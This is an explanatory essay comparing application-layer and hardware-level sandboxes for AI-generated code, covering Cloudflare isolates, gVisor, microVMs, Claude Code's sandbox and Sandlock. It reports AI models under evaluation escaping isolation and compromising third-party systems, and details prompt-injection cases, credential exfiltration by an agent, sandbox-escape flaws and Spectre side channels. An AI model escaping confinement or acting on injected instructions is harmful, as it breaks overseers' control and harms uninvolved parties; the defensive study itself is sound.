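# Application-layer and hardware-level isolation for running untrusted AI-generated code

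## The boundary between untrusted code and the host

Application-layer isolation and hardware-level isolation are two ways of confining a program whose behaviour nobody has checked. The need for them has grown with AI systems that write and run code. A chatbot may write and run a short Python program to answer a question about a spreadsheet. A coding agent, an AI system that works on a software project by issuing commands, may install packages, run tests and edit files for hours. Often no person reads the code before it runs. An isolation boundary stops such code from reaching what lies outside it, and a sandbox is the space inside the boundary. Application-layer isolation enforces the boundary in software, through a language runtime, rules in the operating system, or a program that stands in for part of the operating system. Hardware-level isolation uses features of the processor to run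 the code in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system.

### Why the code counts as untrusted

A model may mistakenly delete a directory, or invent a package name and install malware that an attacker has published under it. It can also be redirected by a sentence planted in a web page, file or tool output, because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text. This attack is called prompt injection. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox, counts both generated commands and attacker-controlled data among the dangers on a developer's machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for Macs, treats the agent itself as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox, regardless of why it became hostile.

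Screening code before it runs is not enough, as a case in NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* shows. The company's red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses, examined an internal analytics tool that used the third-party library PandasAI to turn plain-language questions into Python and run the result. PandasAI already filtered the generated code for dangerous operations, but the libraries it permitted had imported untrusted ones, and the team reached forbidden functions through them. The team could then use crafted input to make the tool run commands they chose. PandasAI's maintainers later added a language-model check, which NVIDIA thinks can also be bypassed, and an extension that runs the code in a container.

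Filtering can fail whichever library is used, because a filter checks a program's text. A Python program can build the name of a function at runtime and then call it, so the text may contain nothing the filter would flag. An isolation boundary acts later, when the program tries to open a file or a network connection. NVIDIA still recommends filtering, but as an extra layer.

### One file read, from program to disk

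Suppose the generated program has to read a file of sales figures. The running program is a process, which consists of its code and its memory. The processor executes a process in a restricted mode, in which it can compute with its own memory but cannot operate the disk or the network card. To use those devices, it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full privileges. To read the file, the program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel finds the file, checks whether this user may read it, and looks for the data in the page cache, the part of memory where Linux keeps recently used file contents. If the data are there, the kernel copies them to the process immediately. Otherwise it fetches them from the disk, which typically takes orders of magnitude longer.

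Cardoso (2026), in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, describes a process as a client of the kernel. An operator can restrict the client's requests, but the kernel that serves it stays privileged. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), and tens of millions of lines of kernel code behind them. The attack surface is the code that an attacker's input can reach. A bug there may give the program control of the host kernel (the kernel of the physical machine) and so of everything else on that machine. A boundary can be placed at four points along the path of the file read.

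The earliest boundary is the language runtime, the software that executes the program's instructions. Code in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that began in web browsers, cannot make system calls. It can call only functions that the surrounding program passes to it, so if none of them reads files, the code cannot read the sales figures. Isolates, separate instances of a JavaScript engine's memory and state, work in much the same way, and many of them can share one process. Safety then depends on the runtime, because a memory bug in it could let one piece of code read the data of all the others in the process.

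Further along, the system call reaches the host kernel, which checks it against rules attached to the process before carrying it out. Linux mechanisms for this include seccomp, which filters system calls by type, and Landlock, which restricts the parts of the file system a process may access. Seccomp would normally allow our file read, since nearly every program reads files, but Landlock could refuse it because the file is outside the project folder. A container combines such rules with two other kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of files, network and process list, and control groups (cgroups) cap the memory, processor time and number of processes it may use.

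The host kernel still executes every system call that these restrictions allow. Docker, the most familiar container software, blocks around 40 to 50 system calls by default, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, checked the kernel version reported inside five sandbox products on the same server, and the container product returned the host's exact version string. Any published flaw that an ordinary program can trigger in an unpatched host kernel is therefore also present inside such a container, although a rule may block access to it.

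A user-space kernel, such as Google's open-source sandbox gVisor, moves the boundary to a separate program that handles system calls itself. When the untrusted code requests the sales figures, gVisor looks up the file in the sandbox's own file tree and, if it needs data from outside, makes its own, much more limited calls to the host kernel. An attacker would have to take over the user-space kernel first and then find a host-kernel bug reachable through those limited calls.

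A program in a virtual machine runs on its own complete kernel, the guest kernel. The hypervisor uses the processor's virtualisation features to isolate the guest from the host. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host kernel. An ordinary host program, the virtual machine monitor, sets up the machine and supplies its virtual disk and network card. Firecracker, for example, is a monitor for microVMs, virtual machines that start fast and use little memory because they have so few devices.

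The file read now takes a longer path, which *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces for several systems. The guest kernel handles the system call and checks its own page cache. On a miss, it requests blocks from the virtual disk, the monitor turns that request into a read from the host's storage, and the host kernel supplies the data. The host kernel receives a request for a stretch of a disk, without the name of any file in the sandbox. If the operator shares a host folder with the virtual machine, however, requests for individual host files cross the boundary again.

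A program that takes over the guest kernel still has to break the monitor or KVM to reach the host. Together they are a much smaller target than all of Linux, but KVM is part of the host kernel, so a virtual machine reduces reliance on the host kernel without ending it. Cardoso seems right that a stronger boundary means "betting on different code", whether that code is a runtime, a user-space kernel, or a guest kernel and its monitor.

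### Where software ends and hardware begins

Authors disagree about how to classify gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) lists it under "VM-based containers", along with Kata Containers, which runs each container workload in a real virtual machine. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, puts it in the same tier as Docker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which covers running agents in large container clusters, presents gVisor and Kata as two options for code that needs stronger isolation than a container provides. Andronchik and Lokhmakov put user-space kernels such as gVisor in a separate class.

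The confusion arises because gVisor can run in a mode that uses KVM. Abudraham and colleagues explain that this mode boots no guest kernel. The processor's virtualisation features help to separate memory and switch between address spaces, while the same user-space program still answers the system calls. gVisor's documentation describes the system as an application kernel, not a hypervisor. The useful test is whether a guest kernel in a virtual machine answers the program's system calls. If so, the isolation is hardware-level. If a user-space kernel answers them, the isolation is application-layer, even when that kernel uses virtualisation instructions.

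### Leaks that no boundary refuses

A side channel leaks information through a measurable side effect, such as the time an operation takes, rather than through a read that a boundary could refuse. Sandboxes on one machine share a processor, memory and often storage, so the problem arises at every position on the path. For example, processors guess which way a program will branch and run ahead on the guess. A wrong guess leaves traces in the processor's cache even after the processor discards the result, and Spectre attacks recover data from those traces. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, used a Spectre attack to carry a secret from one isolate to another on Cloudflare's production servers, at up to 12 bits a second and with about 99% accuracy. They attacked only their own test programs, and Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack. Abudraham and colleagues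 timed file reads and could tell whether a neighbouring sandbox had recently read the same data, under Docker, under gVisor and between virtual machines. The signal disappeared between virtual machines when their storage bypassed the host's page cache, which suggests that storage settings can matter as much as the choice of boundary. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) reported no known complete defence against Spectre with isolates, processes, containers or virtual machines. Wang and Zheng leave side channels out of their threat model, as do Andronchik and Lokhmakov, so neither study's results cover this risk.

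### What runs in the sandbox, and whom it can harm

Wang and Zheng consider a Python snippet that runs for 50 milliseconds. An agent may run dozens of such commands a minute, so a few hundred milliseconds of preparation before each one adds a delay that the user notices. Who bears the risk depends on where the snippet runs. On the user's own computer, it runs alongside private files and SSH keys, which give access to remote servers. In a cloud service, it may share a machine with code from other tenants (customers or users), whose data is also exposed if the snippet escapes its sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for every session because a reused one can contaminate the next user's work even without an escape.

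A coding session may last for hours and needs a shell, package managers, a folder that persists between commands, and usually network access. The user has the most to lose in this kind of session, and the agent can do damage without escaping the sandbox. As Cardoso points out, an agent that can read a private code repository and reach the internet can leak the repository.

*Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (February 2026) argues that the realistic threat on a laptop is a helpful agent that is occasionally careless, rather than a kernel exploit. On this view, rules in the host kernel are enough. That argument is weaker now. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July, OpenAI models under evaluation exploited vulnerabilities to escape their isolated environments and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI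 models. The evaluations tested hacking ability with reduced safeguards, conditions far from those of an ordinary coding session, but the models still attacked their confinement and harmed a company that had no part in the tests.

The third kind of work is training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and scores the results. This can require thousands of sandboxes running in parallel, each of which must return quickly to a known state. The operator, whoever runs the machines, is the most exposed party because hostile code could move into its internal network and a runaway program could run up its bill. If the machines belong to someone else, the developer also faces the risk that an untrustworthy machine will interfere with the code, and most sandboxes do little to protect against that.

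### Measures of comparison

*Sandboxing technologies*, an online handbook, compares sandboxes by security, performance, start-up speed and compatibility. The following sections compare every system on five measures adapted from that list: the strength of the boundary, the quality of the rules, start-up speed, compatibility, and cost and operating work, which replaces performance. Security is split into boundary and rules because a sandbox can have a strong boundary and careless rules, or the reverse.

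Cold start is the time from requesting a new sandbox to running the first instruction of the code, with nothing prepared in advance. The last condition matters when reading published figures, because many operators keep a pool of sandboxes running or restore a saved copy of one, which shortens the wait but not the cold start. The idle sandboxes in the pool use memory, which belongs under cost.

Compatibility is the range of programs that run unmodified. It tends to be narrowest in language runtimes and widest where programs can call a real Linux kernel, but the gap changes over time. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* first described WebAssembly as not yet viable for arbitrary code. Six days later, its author added a correction noting that a port of Python to WebAssembly already supported common scientific packages.

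Reliance on the host kernel is the amount of host-kernel code that the sandboxed program can reach, directly or indirectly. Reliance on policy is how much safety depends on correct rules about which folders the code may open, which credentials it holds, and which network destinations it may contact (the egress allowlist). Code in a microVM with an unrestricted network connection can send out every secret placed inside it, however good the virtual machine is. Even a short allowlist may not prevent this. Wang and Zheng note that an attacker may control an endpoint behind the same address as a legitimate service, so a rule based on addresses lets both through.

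Cost and operating work covers the hardware bill, which depends heavily on density (the number of sandboxes one machine can hold at once), and the labour of setting up and maintaining the system. That labour is easy to underestimate. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* presents its microVM set-up as nearly the same as a container's, but then warns that the default memory is too small, so the system may kill programs. It also warns that the microVM ignores the user account named in the container's build file and starts with administrator rights. Inconvenience also weakens security if it leads people to work without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis of 68 users of coding agents, reached mostly through the author's own contacts and university, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox.

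## Cloudflare Dynamic Workers: isolation inside the JavaScript engine

Cloudflare runs its customers' programs, which it calls Workers, in isolates, and has done so since the service began about eight years ago. This places the isolation boundary in the language runtime, the earliest point on the path. In March 2026 the company opened a public beta of Dynamic Workers, which let one Worker create another from code supplied at runtime. This suits code that a language model has just written. The model can write one short program that calls several outside services and returns only the final result, instead of requesting each call separately and reading every intermediate answer. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* documentation, this can save up to 80% of the tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge.

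### Many heaps in one process

V8, the JavaScript engine that Google built for its Chrome browser, turns JavaScript into machine code and runs it. Each isolate has its own heap, the area of memory that holds the objects a program creates. JavaScript code can only reach objects by following references, not by naming a memory address, and those references stay within the heap. Two isolates can therefore share a process, and even a thread, without being able to read each other's data, provided V8 has no bug.

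As with WebAssembly, the code cannot make system calls and can use only the functions that the surrounding program supplies. Cloudflare supplies `fetch`, which sends a web request, but nothing that opens a file on the host. Cloudflare's *Security model* sums this up as "No API means no access", where an API is the set of functions that one program offers to another.

Cloudflare chose this design to fit many tenants on each machine. It wants every customer's code available in every location, including small ones with few machines, so one machine has to hold thousands of active tenants and can give each no more than a couple of megabytes of memory. A single processor core may switch between thousands of tenants every second. Cloudflare estimates that running each tenant in a separate process could easily take ten times as much processor time.

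### Loading, running and discarding generated code

Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, give the example of a request to summarise Alice's recent messages in a chat room. The developer has written a parent Worker that connects to the chat service. The parent gives the model a description of a chat-room object, which has functions to read the history, subscribe to new messages and post a message. The model writes two lines of JavaScript that fetch the last 1,000 messages and keep those from Alice.

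The parent passes this text to a function named `load`, together with the chat-room object and a network setting, `globalOutbound`. If `globalOutbound` is `null`, any attempt to open a network connection fails with an error. The runtime creates a fresh isolate, usually on the same machine as the parent and sometimes on the same thread. The parent then calls the function that the model wrote. When that code requests the chat history, the runtime passes the request to the parent, which calls the chat service and returns the messages. The generated code never holds the password for the chat service, so it cannot leak it. Once the parent has the result, it can discard the isolate. The next call to `load` creates a new one even if the code is identical.

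A developer can also limit each run's processor time and outgoing requests, for instance to 10 milliseconds and five requests. For code that will run repeatedly, the function `get` keeps an isolate in memory under an ID and may reuse it. Data that one request leaves in the program's variables may then remain for the next request, so users whose data must stay separate should not share an ID.

Leaving out `globalOutbound` is risky because the new Worker then inherits its parent's network access, which usually means the whole public internet. If the Worker needs some network access, the developer can route each request through a function that permits only certain destinations, adds credentials or keeps a log, as Cloudflare's *Egress control* explains.

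Varda and colleagues prefer passing in objects to filtering web requests. A filter must determine what each request would do, while an object exposes only the functions its developer wrote. This advantage depends on which functions the developer includes. The chat-room object includes a function for posting messages. If the generated code also receives the user's calendar, a prompt injection in the chat history could lead the model to write code that posts the calendar to the room, and blocking network access would not prevent this. An assistant that only needs to summarise the chat should therefore receive a read-only object.

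### Speed, memory and price

Varda and colleagues say an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. By their estimate, an isolate starts about 100 times faster and uses 10 to 100 times less memory. They name no container product and describe no test, so these are the company's own round numbers. The order of magnitude is believable, but the ratio matters only for jobs that either could do, because a container provides a complete Linux environment and an isolate does not. Container startup times are also changing. Cloudflare's own containers took a median of 1.7 seconds to start a trivial program in a July test by Alchemy (2026), a maker of deployment tools, and Cloudflare (2026) announced in September that they now start six times faster.

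Cloudflare charges $0.002 per day for each unique Dynamic Worker. It waived the charge at first and began billing on 26 May 2026, and its documentation still listed that rate in October. The first 1,000 Workers each month are free, and every call to `load` counts as a new Worker. Running a million one-off snippets in a month therefore costs 999,000 × $0.002, or just under $2,000, excluding charges for processor time and requests.

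Beyond a monthly allowance, Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists $0.02 per million milliseconds of processor time and $0.30 per million requests. A million runs of 10 milliseconds each would therefore add at most $0.50 to the charge for creating the Workers, which makes up nearly the whole bill. By contrast, a program that receives a million requests in a day under one stable ID incurs the creation charge only once.

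Varda and colleagues say the charge for creating a Worker is typically negligible compared with the cost of having a model generate the code. That is plausible for an assistant that writes one program per question. The charge is harder to ignore for an agent that runs 30 snippets a minute, which would create 1,800 Workers and add $3.60 to the bill every hour.

### Programs that do not fit

Dynamic Workers accept JavaScript, Python and WebAssembly. Cloudflare strongly recommends JavaScript for one-off generated code because Python Workers currently take much longer to start. Before loading the code, developers have to compile any TypeScript (JavaScript with type declarations) and bundle any third-party libraries. Cloudflare provides a tool that does both at runtime.

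Varda and colleagues argue that the restriction matters little, because models can write any major language and have trained on a huge amount of JavaScript. This is convincing for short programs that call a few services and combine the answers. Zite, whose users build business applications through a chat interface, reports millions of such executions a day on Dynamic Workers. The argument fails when the task needs a program that already exists. An agent repairing a Python project has to run that project's tests, however well it writes JavaScript. Code in an isolate has no shell and cannot start a compiler, the version-control program git or any other ordinary Linux program. Cloudflare offers a library that lets generated code search, compare and edit files in the company's storage service, but the code cannot run those files as Linux programs.

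Cloudflare accepts this limit. Its *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) says that coding agents "genuinely need containers", which Cloudflare also sells. Cloudflare's *Changelog* lists their uses as resource-intensive applications, other languages and command-line tools that need a full Linux environment. According to Cloudflare, each container runs inside its own virtual machine, so moving a job from an isolate to a Cloudflare container also moves it from application-layer to hardware-level isolation.

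### When V8 has a bug

Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. V8 compiles and optimises any program an attacker sends it, and a mistake in that process can leave the program with an object whose recorded size or type is wrong. The program may then be able to read or write memory outside its own objects, including other customers' data.

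Cloudflare limits the risk from V8 bugs partly by patching quickly. V8 is open source, so attackers can use a published fix to find the bug. Cloudflare's systems build a new version of the runtime as soon as a fix appears, and staff only have to approve its release. Cloudflare says the delay is under 24 hours, compared with the 15 days Google had announced for Chrome. Patching cannot protect against a bug that only the attacker knows about.

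*Safe in the sandbox*, by Corry and Gupta, describes two defences that can help in that case. Many attacks on V8 begin by corrupting an object on the heap, then overwrite a pointer (a stored memory address) to make it lead somewhere else. V8's own sandbox feature replaces full addresses on the heap with 32-bit offsets from a fixed starting address. The largest possible offset is 4 GiB, so any value an attacker writes there still leads to an address within the region that holds the attacker's own objects. Cloudflare gives each isolate a separate region.

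The other defence uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and stops a thread from accessing any area whose label it does not currently hold. Cloudflare has about 12 keys for far more isolates. If it assigns them at random, a stray read from one isolate into another will hit memory with a different key about 92% of the time. The processor then blocks the read, and Cloudflare kills the script and investigates.

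Cloudflare closes the remaining gap for one common kind of attack by packing the sandboxes side by side, 8 GiB each, and assigning the keys in strict rotation. In this attack, the attacker corrupts an array's recorded size and can then reach at most 32 GiB past the sandbox, because the largest index is about four billion and each element takes up to eight bytes. With 12 keys, the next sandbox with the same key starts 96 GiB away, which is out of range. This assumes the attacker cannot yet run their own machine code, which could switch the keys off.

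Cloudflare wraps the whole process in a second sandbox, made from namespaces and seccomp, to contain an attacker who escapes the JavaScript engine. The runtime loads everything it needs and then gives up all access to files and the network. After that, it can only exchange messages with other Cloudflare processes on the machine, which fetch code and forward web requests. An ordinary container cannot be so strict, because it has to load its program from disk after the rules take effect. The attacker can therefore reach very little of the host kernel, but can already access the data of every other tenant in the process.

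Cloudflare runs several copies of the runtime on each machine and groups customers by trust, so that someone on the free plan never shares a process with a large corporate customer. This grouping seems less useful for generated code. A Dynamic Worker usually runs beside its parent, so it presumably gets the parent's trust level, even if nobody at the customer's company has read the code.

Together, these layers replace the separate kernel and memory of a virtual machine. They seem a good substitute for protecting the host, since so few system calls remain, but they protect neighbouring tenants less well. A V8 bug that lets an attacker run machine code exposes every tenant in the process, while the same bug inside a microVM exposes only the attacker's own guest, unless the attacker also has a hypervisor flaw. The layers also depend on Cloudflare's staff and automation, so a developer who embeds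 V8 in their own server does not get the rapid patching, the second sandbox or the grouping of tenants.

### Spectre inside one process

A Spectre attack times the traces left by a processor's incorrect predictions, so it can work without a bug in V8. Cloudflare tries to keep attackers from measuring time. In a Worker, the JavaScript function for the current time returns the time of the last input or output, so it does not advance while code runs. Workers also have no threads or shared memory, which an attacker could use to build a counter. Customers cannot upload machine code, which rules out the processor instructions that read a precise timer or clear data from the cache. Cloudflare also monitors the processor's performance counters and moves any suspicious Worker into its own process.

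The Spectre attack that carried 12 bits a second between isolates got past all of these defences. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen describe how their Worker used a connection to an outside server as its clock. Data in the cache arrives only a few nanoseconds sooner than data outside it, which is far too small a difference to time over a network. They amplified the difference with a pattern of memory accesses that turned a single cache hit or miss into a long series of fast or slow reads. Running in the same process as the victim was easy, because when one Worker sends a request to another, Cloudflare usually starts the second in the first one's process.

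The monitoring missed the attack for two reasons. Cloudflare moved suspicious Workers only after a run had ended, and the researchers kept a single run alive for hours. The traffic to the outside clock also made their Worker look like an ordinary program that uses the network heavily. The attack was 360 times faster than an earlier remote attack, which had leaked 120 bits an hour, and would leak a 256-bit key in about 21 seconds. Cloudflare's *Security model* is out of date, because it still states that the company has been unable to develop a remote timing attack that works in production.

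Cloudflare has since improved its monitoring of long-running and network-heavy Workers. V8's sandbox removed the kind of pointer that the attack exploited, and memory protection keys now block direct reads from one heap into another. Schwarzl and Pedersen regard neither as a complete defence. A developer who runs generated code can make such an attack harder by blocking the network, which removes the outside clock, and by capping processor time at a few milliseconds, which prevents long runs. An object that the parent passes in might still serve as a crude clock.

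### WebAssembly and sandboxes written in JavaScript

WebAssembly confines code through the layout of its memory. A program normally gets one block of bytes and refers to data by its position in that block. The runtime ensures that every read or write stays inside the block, so a memory bug in a C program compiled to WebAssembly can corrupt that program's own data but not the host's. V8's sandbox applies a similar idea to JavaScript when it replaces addresses with offsets. WebAssembly's memory model is simpler than JavaScript's, but the confinement holds only if the runtime compiles the program correctly. Cloudflare runs WebAssembly in V8 too, so developers who choose it still depend on V8 having no exploitable bug.

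SandboxJS, an open-source library, attempts a much weaker form of isolation. It is written in JavaScript and runs untrusted code on the same heap as the host program, checking each object access at runtime. In JavaScript, every `Map` (a type of lookup table) takes its functions from one shared object, so code that alters this object alters every `Map` in the program. SandboxJS therefore marked references to shared objects as protected. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25881* (2026) describes how sandboxed code could remove the mark by putting the reference into an array and taking it out again. The code could then change the host's objects and, in some applications, run commands on the machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-25881* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and lists version 0.8.31 as the fix.

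Researchers found several more escapes from the library around the same time. OSV's *CVE-2026-25520* describes one with a severity rating of 10.0, in which untrusted code obtained the host's `Function` constructor, which let it run any code outside the sandbox. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-25641* (2026), the library checked one property name and then used a different one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26954* (2026) appeared in March, after fixes for the earlier flaws, and again involved an array containing the `Function` constructor.

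SandboxJS fails for much the same reason as PandasAI's filter. It has to anticipate every route to a forbidden object, and JavaScript has a great many. Code in a separate isolate starts with no reference to the host's objects. Cloudflare copies plain data into the isolate and passes function calls to the parent as messages, so there is no shared `Map` object to corrupt. An attacker needs a bug in V8 itself. Google searches V8 for flaws with automated tools and regularly pays five-figure rewards to people who report an escape.

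## Claude Code and Sandlock: rules enforced by the host kernel

A coding agent that repairs a Python project has to run the project's tests, and code in an isolate cannot do that. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, runs tests and other commands as ordinary processes on the user's computer. Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's sandbox, does the same on Linux for any program a developer gives it. Both let the host kernel handle the program's system calls, subject to rules, so most compilers, package managers and test runners work unmodified.

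### From permission prompts to a sandbox

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people give each prompt less attention as they see more of them. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of an agent's requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. But it does mean that users would already be in the habit of approving prompts when a harmful command appeared.

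Anthropic then built a sandbox around shell commands. In its auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because the operating system limits what they can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but Anthropic does not say how many people or what period this covers. The figure also doesn't measure prevented harm. Whether users are safer depends on how well the sandbox prevents the harm that the prompts were meant to prevent.

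Users must enable Claude Code's sandbox themselves. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, but users can configure it not to start in that case.

### How bubblewrap and Seatbelt confine a command

On Linux, Claude Code starts each sandboxed command through bubblewrap, an open-source program that needs no administrator rights. Bubblewrap places the command in new namespaces. The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but nearly everything else in the file system is read-only. Any program the command starts inherits these limits.

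The command's network namespace has no connection to the outside. The command's traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections. The proxy compares the requested hostname with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs a new domain. By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname the sandboxed program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed host while reaching a different one.

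On a Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the sandbox framework built into macOS. The command sees the usual file system, and the kernel checks each operation against a set of rules. A Seatbelt rule can cover a path before anything exists there, whereas bubblewrap protects a file by mounting it read-only, which works only if the file already exists.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw of this kind. If a project had no Claude Code settings file at startup, the Linux sandbox did not protect the file's path, which was in a writable folder. A sandboxed command could create the file and add a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically when a chosen event occurs. The next time Claude Code started, the hook would run with the user's full access. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2, and the sandbox now puts an empty read-only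 placeholder at such paths while a command runs.

The default rules are much looser for reading than for writing. A sandboxed command can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user forbids it. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to find it suspicious, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have helped. The sandbox's default rules would have allowed a shell command to read the credentials. The user would normally have been asked to approve the connection to the unknown server, but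 someone who already trusted the instructions might well have approved it.

### What the sandbox leaves uncovered

Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run in the main Claude Code process, under separate permission rules. A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a folder therefore does not stop the Read tool from reading files there. Hooks run with the user's full access, as do local MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools.

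Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises against relying on the per-command sandbox for fully unattended work. One alternative is the company's sandbox runtime, which runs the entire Claude Code process inside bubblewrap or Seatbelt, along with its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. The user then has to let Claude Code write to its own configuration folder, but must block writes to the files there from which later sessions load hooks and permissions. Otherwise, malicious changes to those files could take effect when someone starts Claude Code without the runtime.

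Shell commands can also leave the per-command sandbox. If a command fails inside it, the model may ask to run it again outside. The user usually sees a prompt before the retry. But if the user has already allowed every command that begins with `curl`, that permission covers `curl` retries too, and no prompt appears. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can lead the main process to run something outside the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries, and an administrator can do so for a whole organisation.

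### Project settings that acted too early

Claude Code also reads settings from the project folder so that a team can share one configuration. A repository downloaded from a stranger therefore brings its own settings. When the user opens a new folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it, but researchers found several ways for a project's settings to take effect before the user had answered.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three flaws in Claude Code. The first let a project's hook run as soon as the user accepted the dialog, although the wording suggested that Claude Code would ask again before executing anything. The second let a project approve its own MCP servers, and Claude Code ran their startup commands before the user could read the dialog. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists version 1.0.111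 as the fix for code that ran before the user accepted the dialog. The third flaw let a project change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. These requests contained the user's API key, which gives access to the paid service, so an attacker could collect the key before the user had agreed to anything. With the key, the attacker could also reach files that the user's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

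Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, found a less obvious route through git. Claude Code ran a few git commands to learn about the folder before showing the trust dialog. Git reads settings from the same folder, and some of those settings name programs for git to run. After Anthropic removed the command that Nizry had first exploited, Nizry found another exploitable one. Version 2.0.71 fixed the problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026), versions before 2.1.53 let a project select the mode that skips permission prompts, which also suppressed the trust dialog.

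In these attacks, the main process acted on the settings itself, outside the per-command sandbox, so turning that sandbox on would not have stopped them. None of them broke bubblewrap, Seatbelt or the host kernel. Anthropic's general fix was to not read or run project configuration until the user accepts the dialog. After that, safety depends on whether the user was right to trust the folder.

### Sandlock's division of work

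Wang and Zheng sort rules by when they can be decided. Whether a program may write to a folder can be settled before the program starts, so Sandlock gives that rule to the kernel. The server a program will contact may not be known until it makes the call, so a separate process has to decide then whether to allow it.

Landlock enforces the fixed rules on files and network ports. Before the untrusted program starts, its process builds a list of permissions and applies it to itself. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, a single rule allows reading under `/usr`, and the kernel denies all other file access that the list covers. The program inherits these limits and cannot loosen them. Sandlock also uses Landlock to restrict signals and some local connections between processes.

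Seccomp handles system calls that Landlock does not cover. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at each system call. It can check the call's number and arguments, but an argument is often a pointer to data in memory, which the filter cannot follow. For example, a program contacts a server by passing a pointer to the server's address, so the filter can block all connections but cannot allow or block specific servers. The Linux kernel documentation page *seccomp filter* describes filtering as a way to expose less of the kernel, and adds that it "isn't a sandbox".

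Sandlock leaves decisions that need more information to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. When the program makes a call that the filter has marked, the kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can read the program's memory, then refuse the call, let it continue, or carry it out itself. It can also redirect file changes into a separate layer, which the user later keeps or discards. This helps protect against mistaken deletions, which ordinary write permission would allow.

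Sandlock can also connect several commands in a pipeline and give each its own rules. One command, with no network access, might read a private spreadsheet and pass selected figures to a second command that can use the network but cannot open the spreadsheet. A prompt injection that takes over one command gains only that command's permissions. Wang and Zheng caution that the first command still controls what it passes on, and that the developer has to divide the task sensibly.

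### The race over a call's arguments

Suppose the policy allows connections only to a package registry, the server from which a package manager downloads libraries. A hostile program has two threads that share memory. The first thread requests a connection and passes a pointer to the registry's address. The kernel pauses this thread while the supervisor reads the address, finds that the policy allows it and lets the call continue. After the supervisor has read the address but before the kernel uses it, the second thread replaces it in memory with the attacker's. The kernel then follows the pointer and connects to the attacker's server.

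Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Because of it, the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the notification mechanism as "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". Sandlock uses the mechanism for that purpose, so its safety depends on how it prevents the race.

When the program tries to open a network connection, the supervisor copies the address once and checks the copy. It then obtains its own handle to the program's socket (the kernel object for the connection) and connects it using the checked copy. The original call never continues, so a later change to the program's memory doesn't affect the connection. According to the Linux man-pages, the mechanism exists so that a supervisor can perform calls on a program's behalf.

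The same method does not work for `execve`, which replaces a process's program with a new one, because the process has to make that call itself. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could alter the relevant memory, reads the arguments, and only then lets the call continue. If it cannot freeze them all, it denies the call. This seems more fragile than copying an address, since missing a single thread would reopen the race. Wang and Zheng reduce the reliance on this check by treating command names only as hints, because a hostile program can rename `curl` or contain its own version of it. Sandlock leaves file paths to Landlock, which checks the file the kernel is about to open, so the supervisor never has to judge a path that the program could change.

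### One policy, from installation to tests

Wang and Zheng give the example of an agent that runs `npm install` to fetch a JavaScript project's libraries and then runs the tests. The two steps need different permissions:

| | Installing packages | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| May read | System files and the project | System files and the project |
| May write | The `node_modules` folder, the package cache and a temporary folder | A temporary folder |
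| May contact | The package registry | Nothing |

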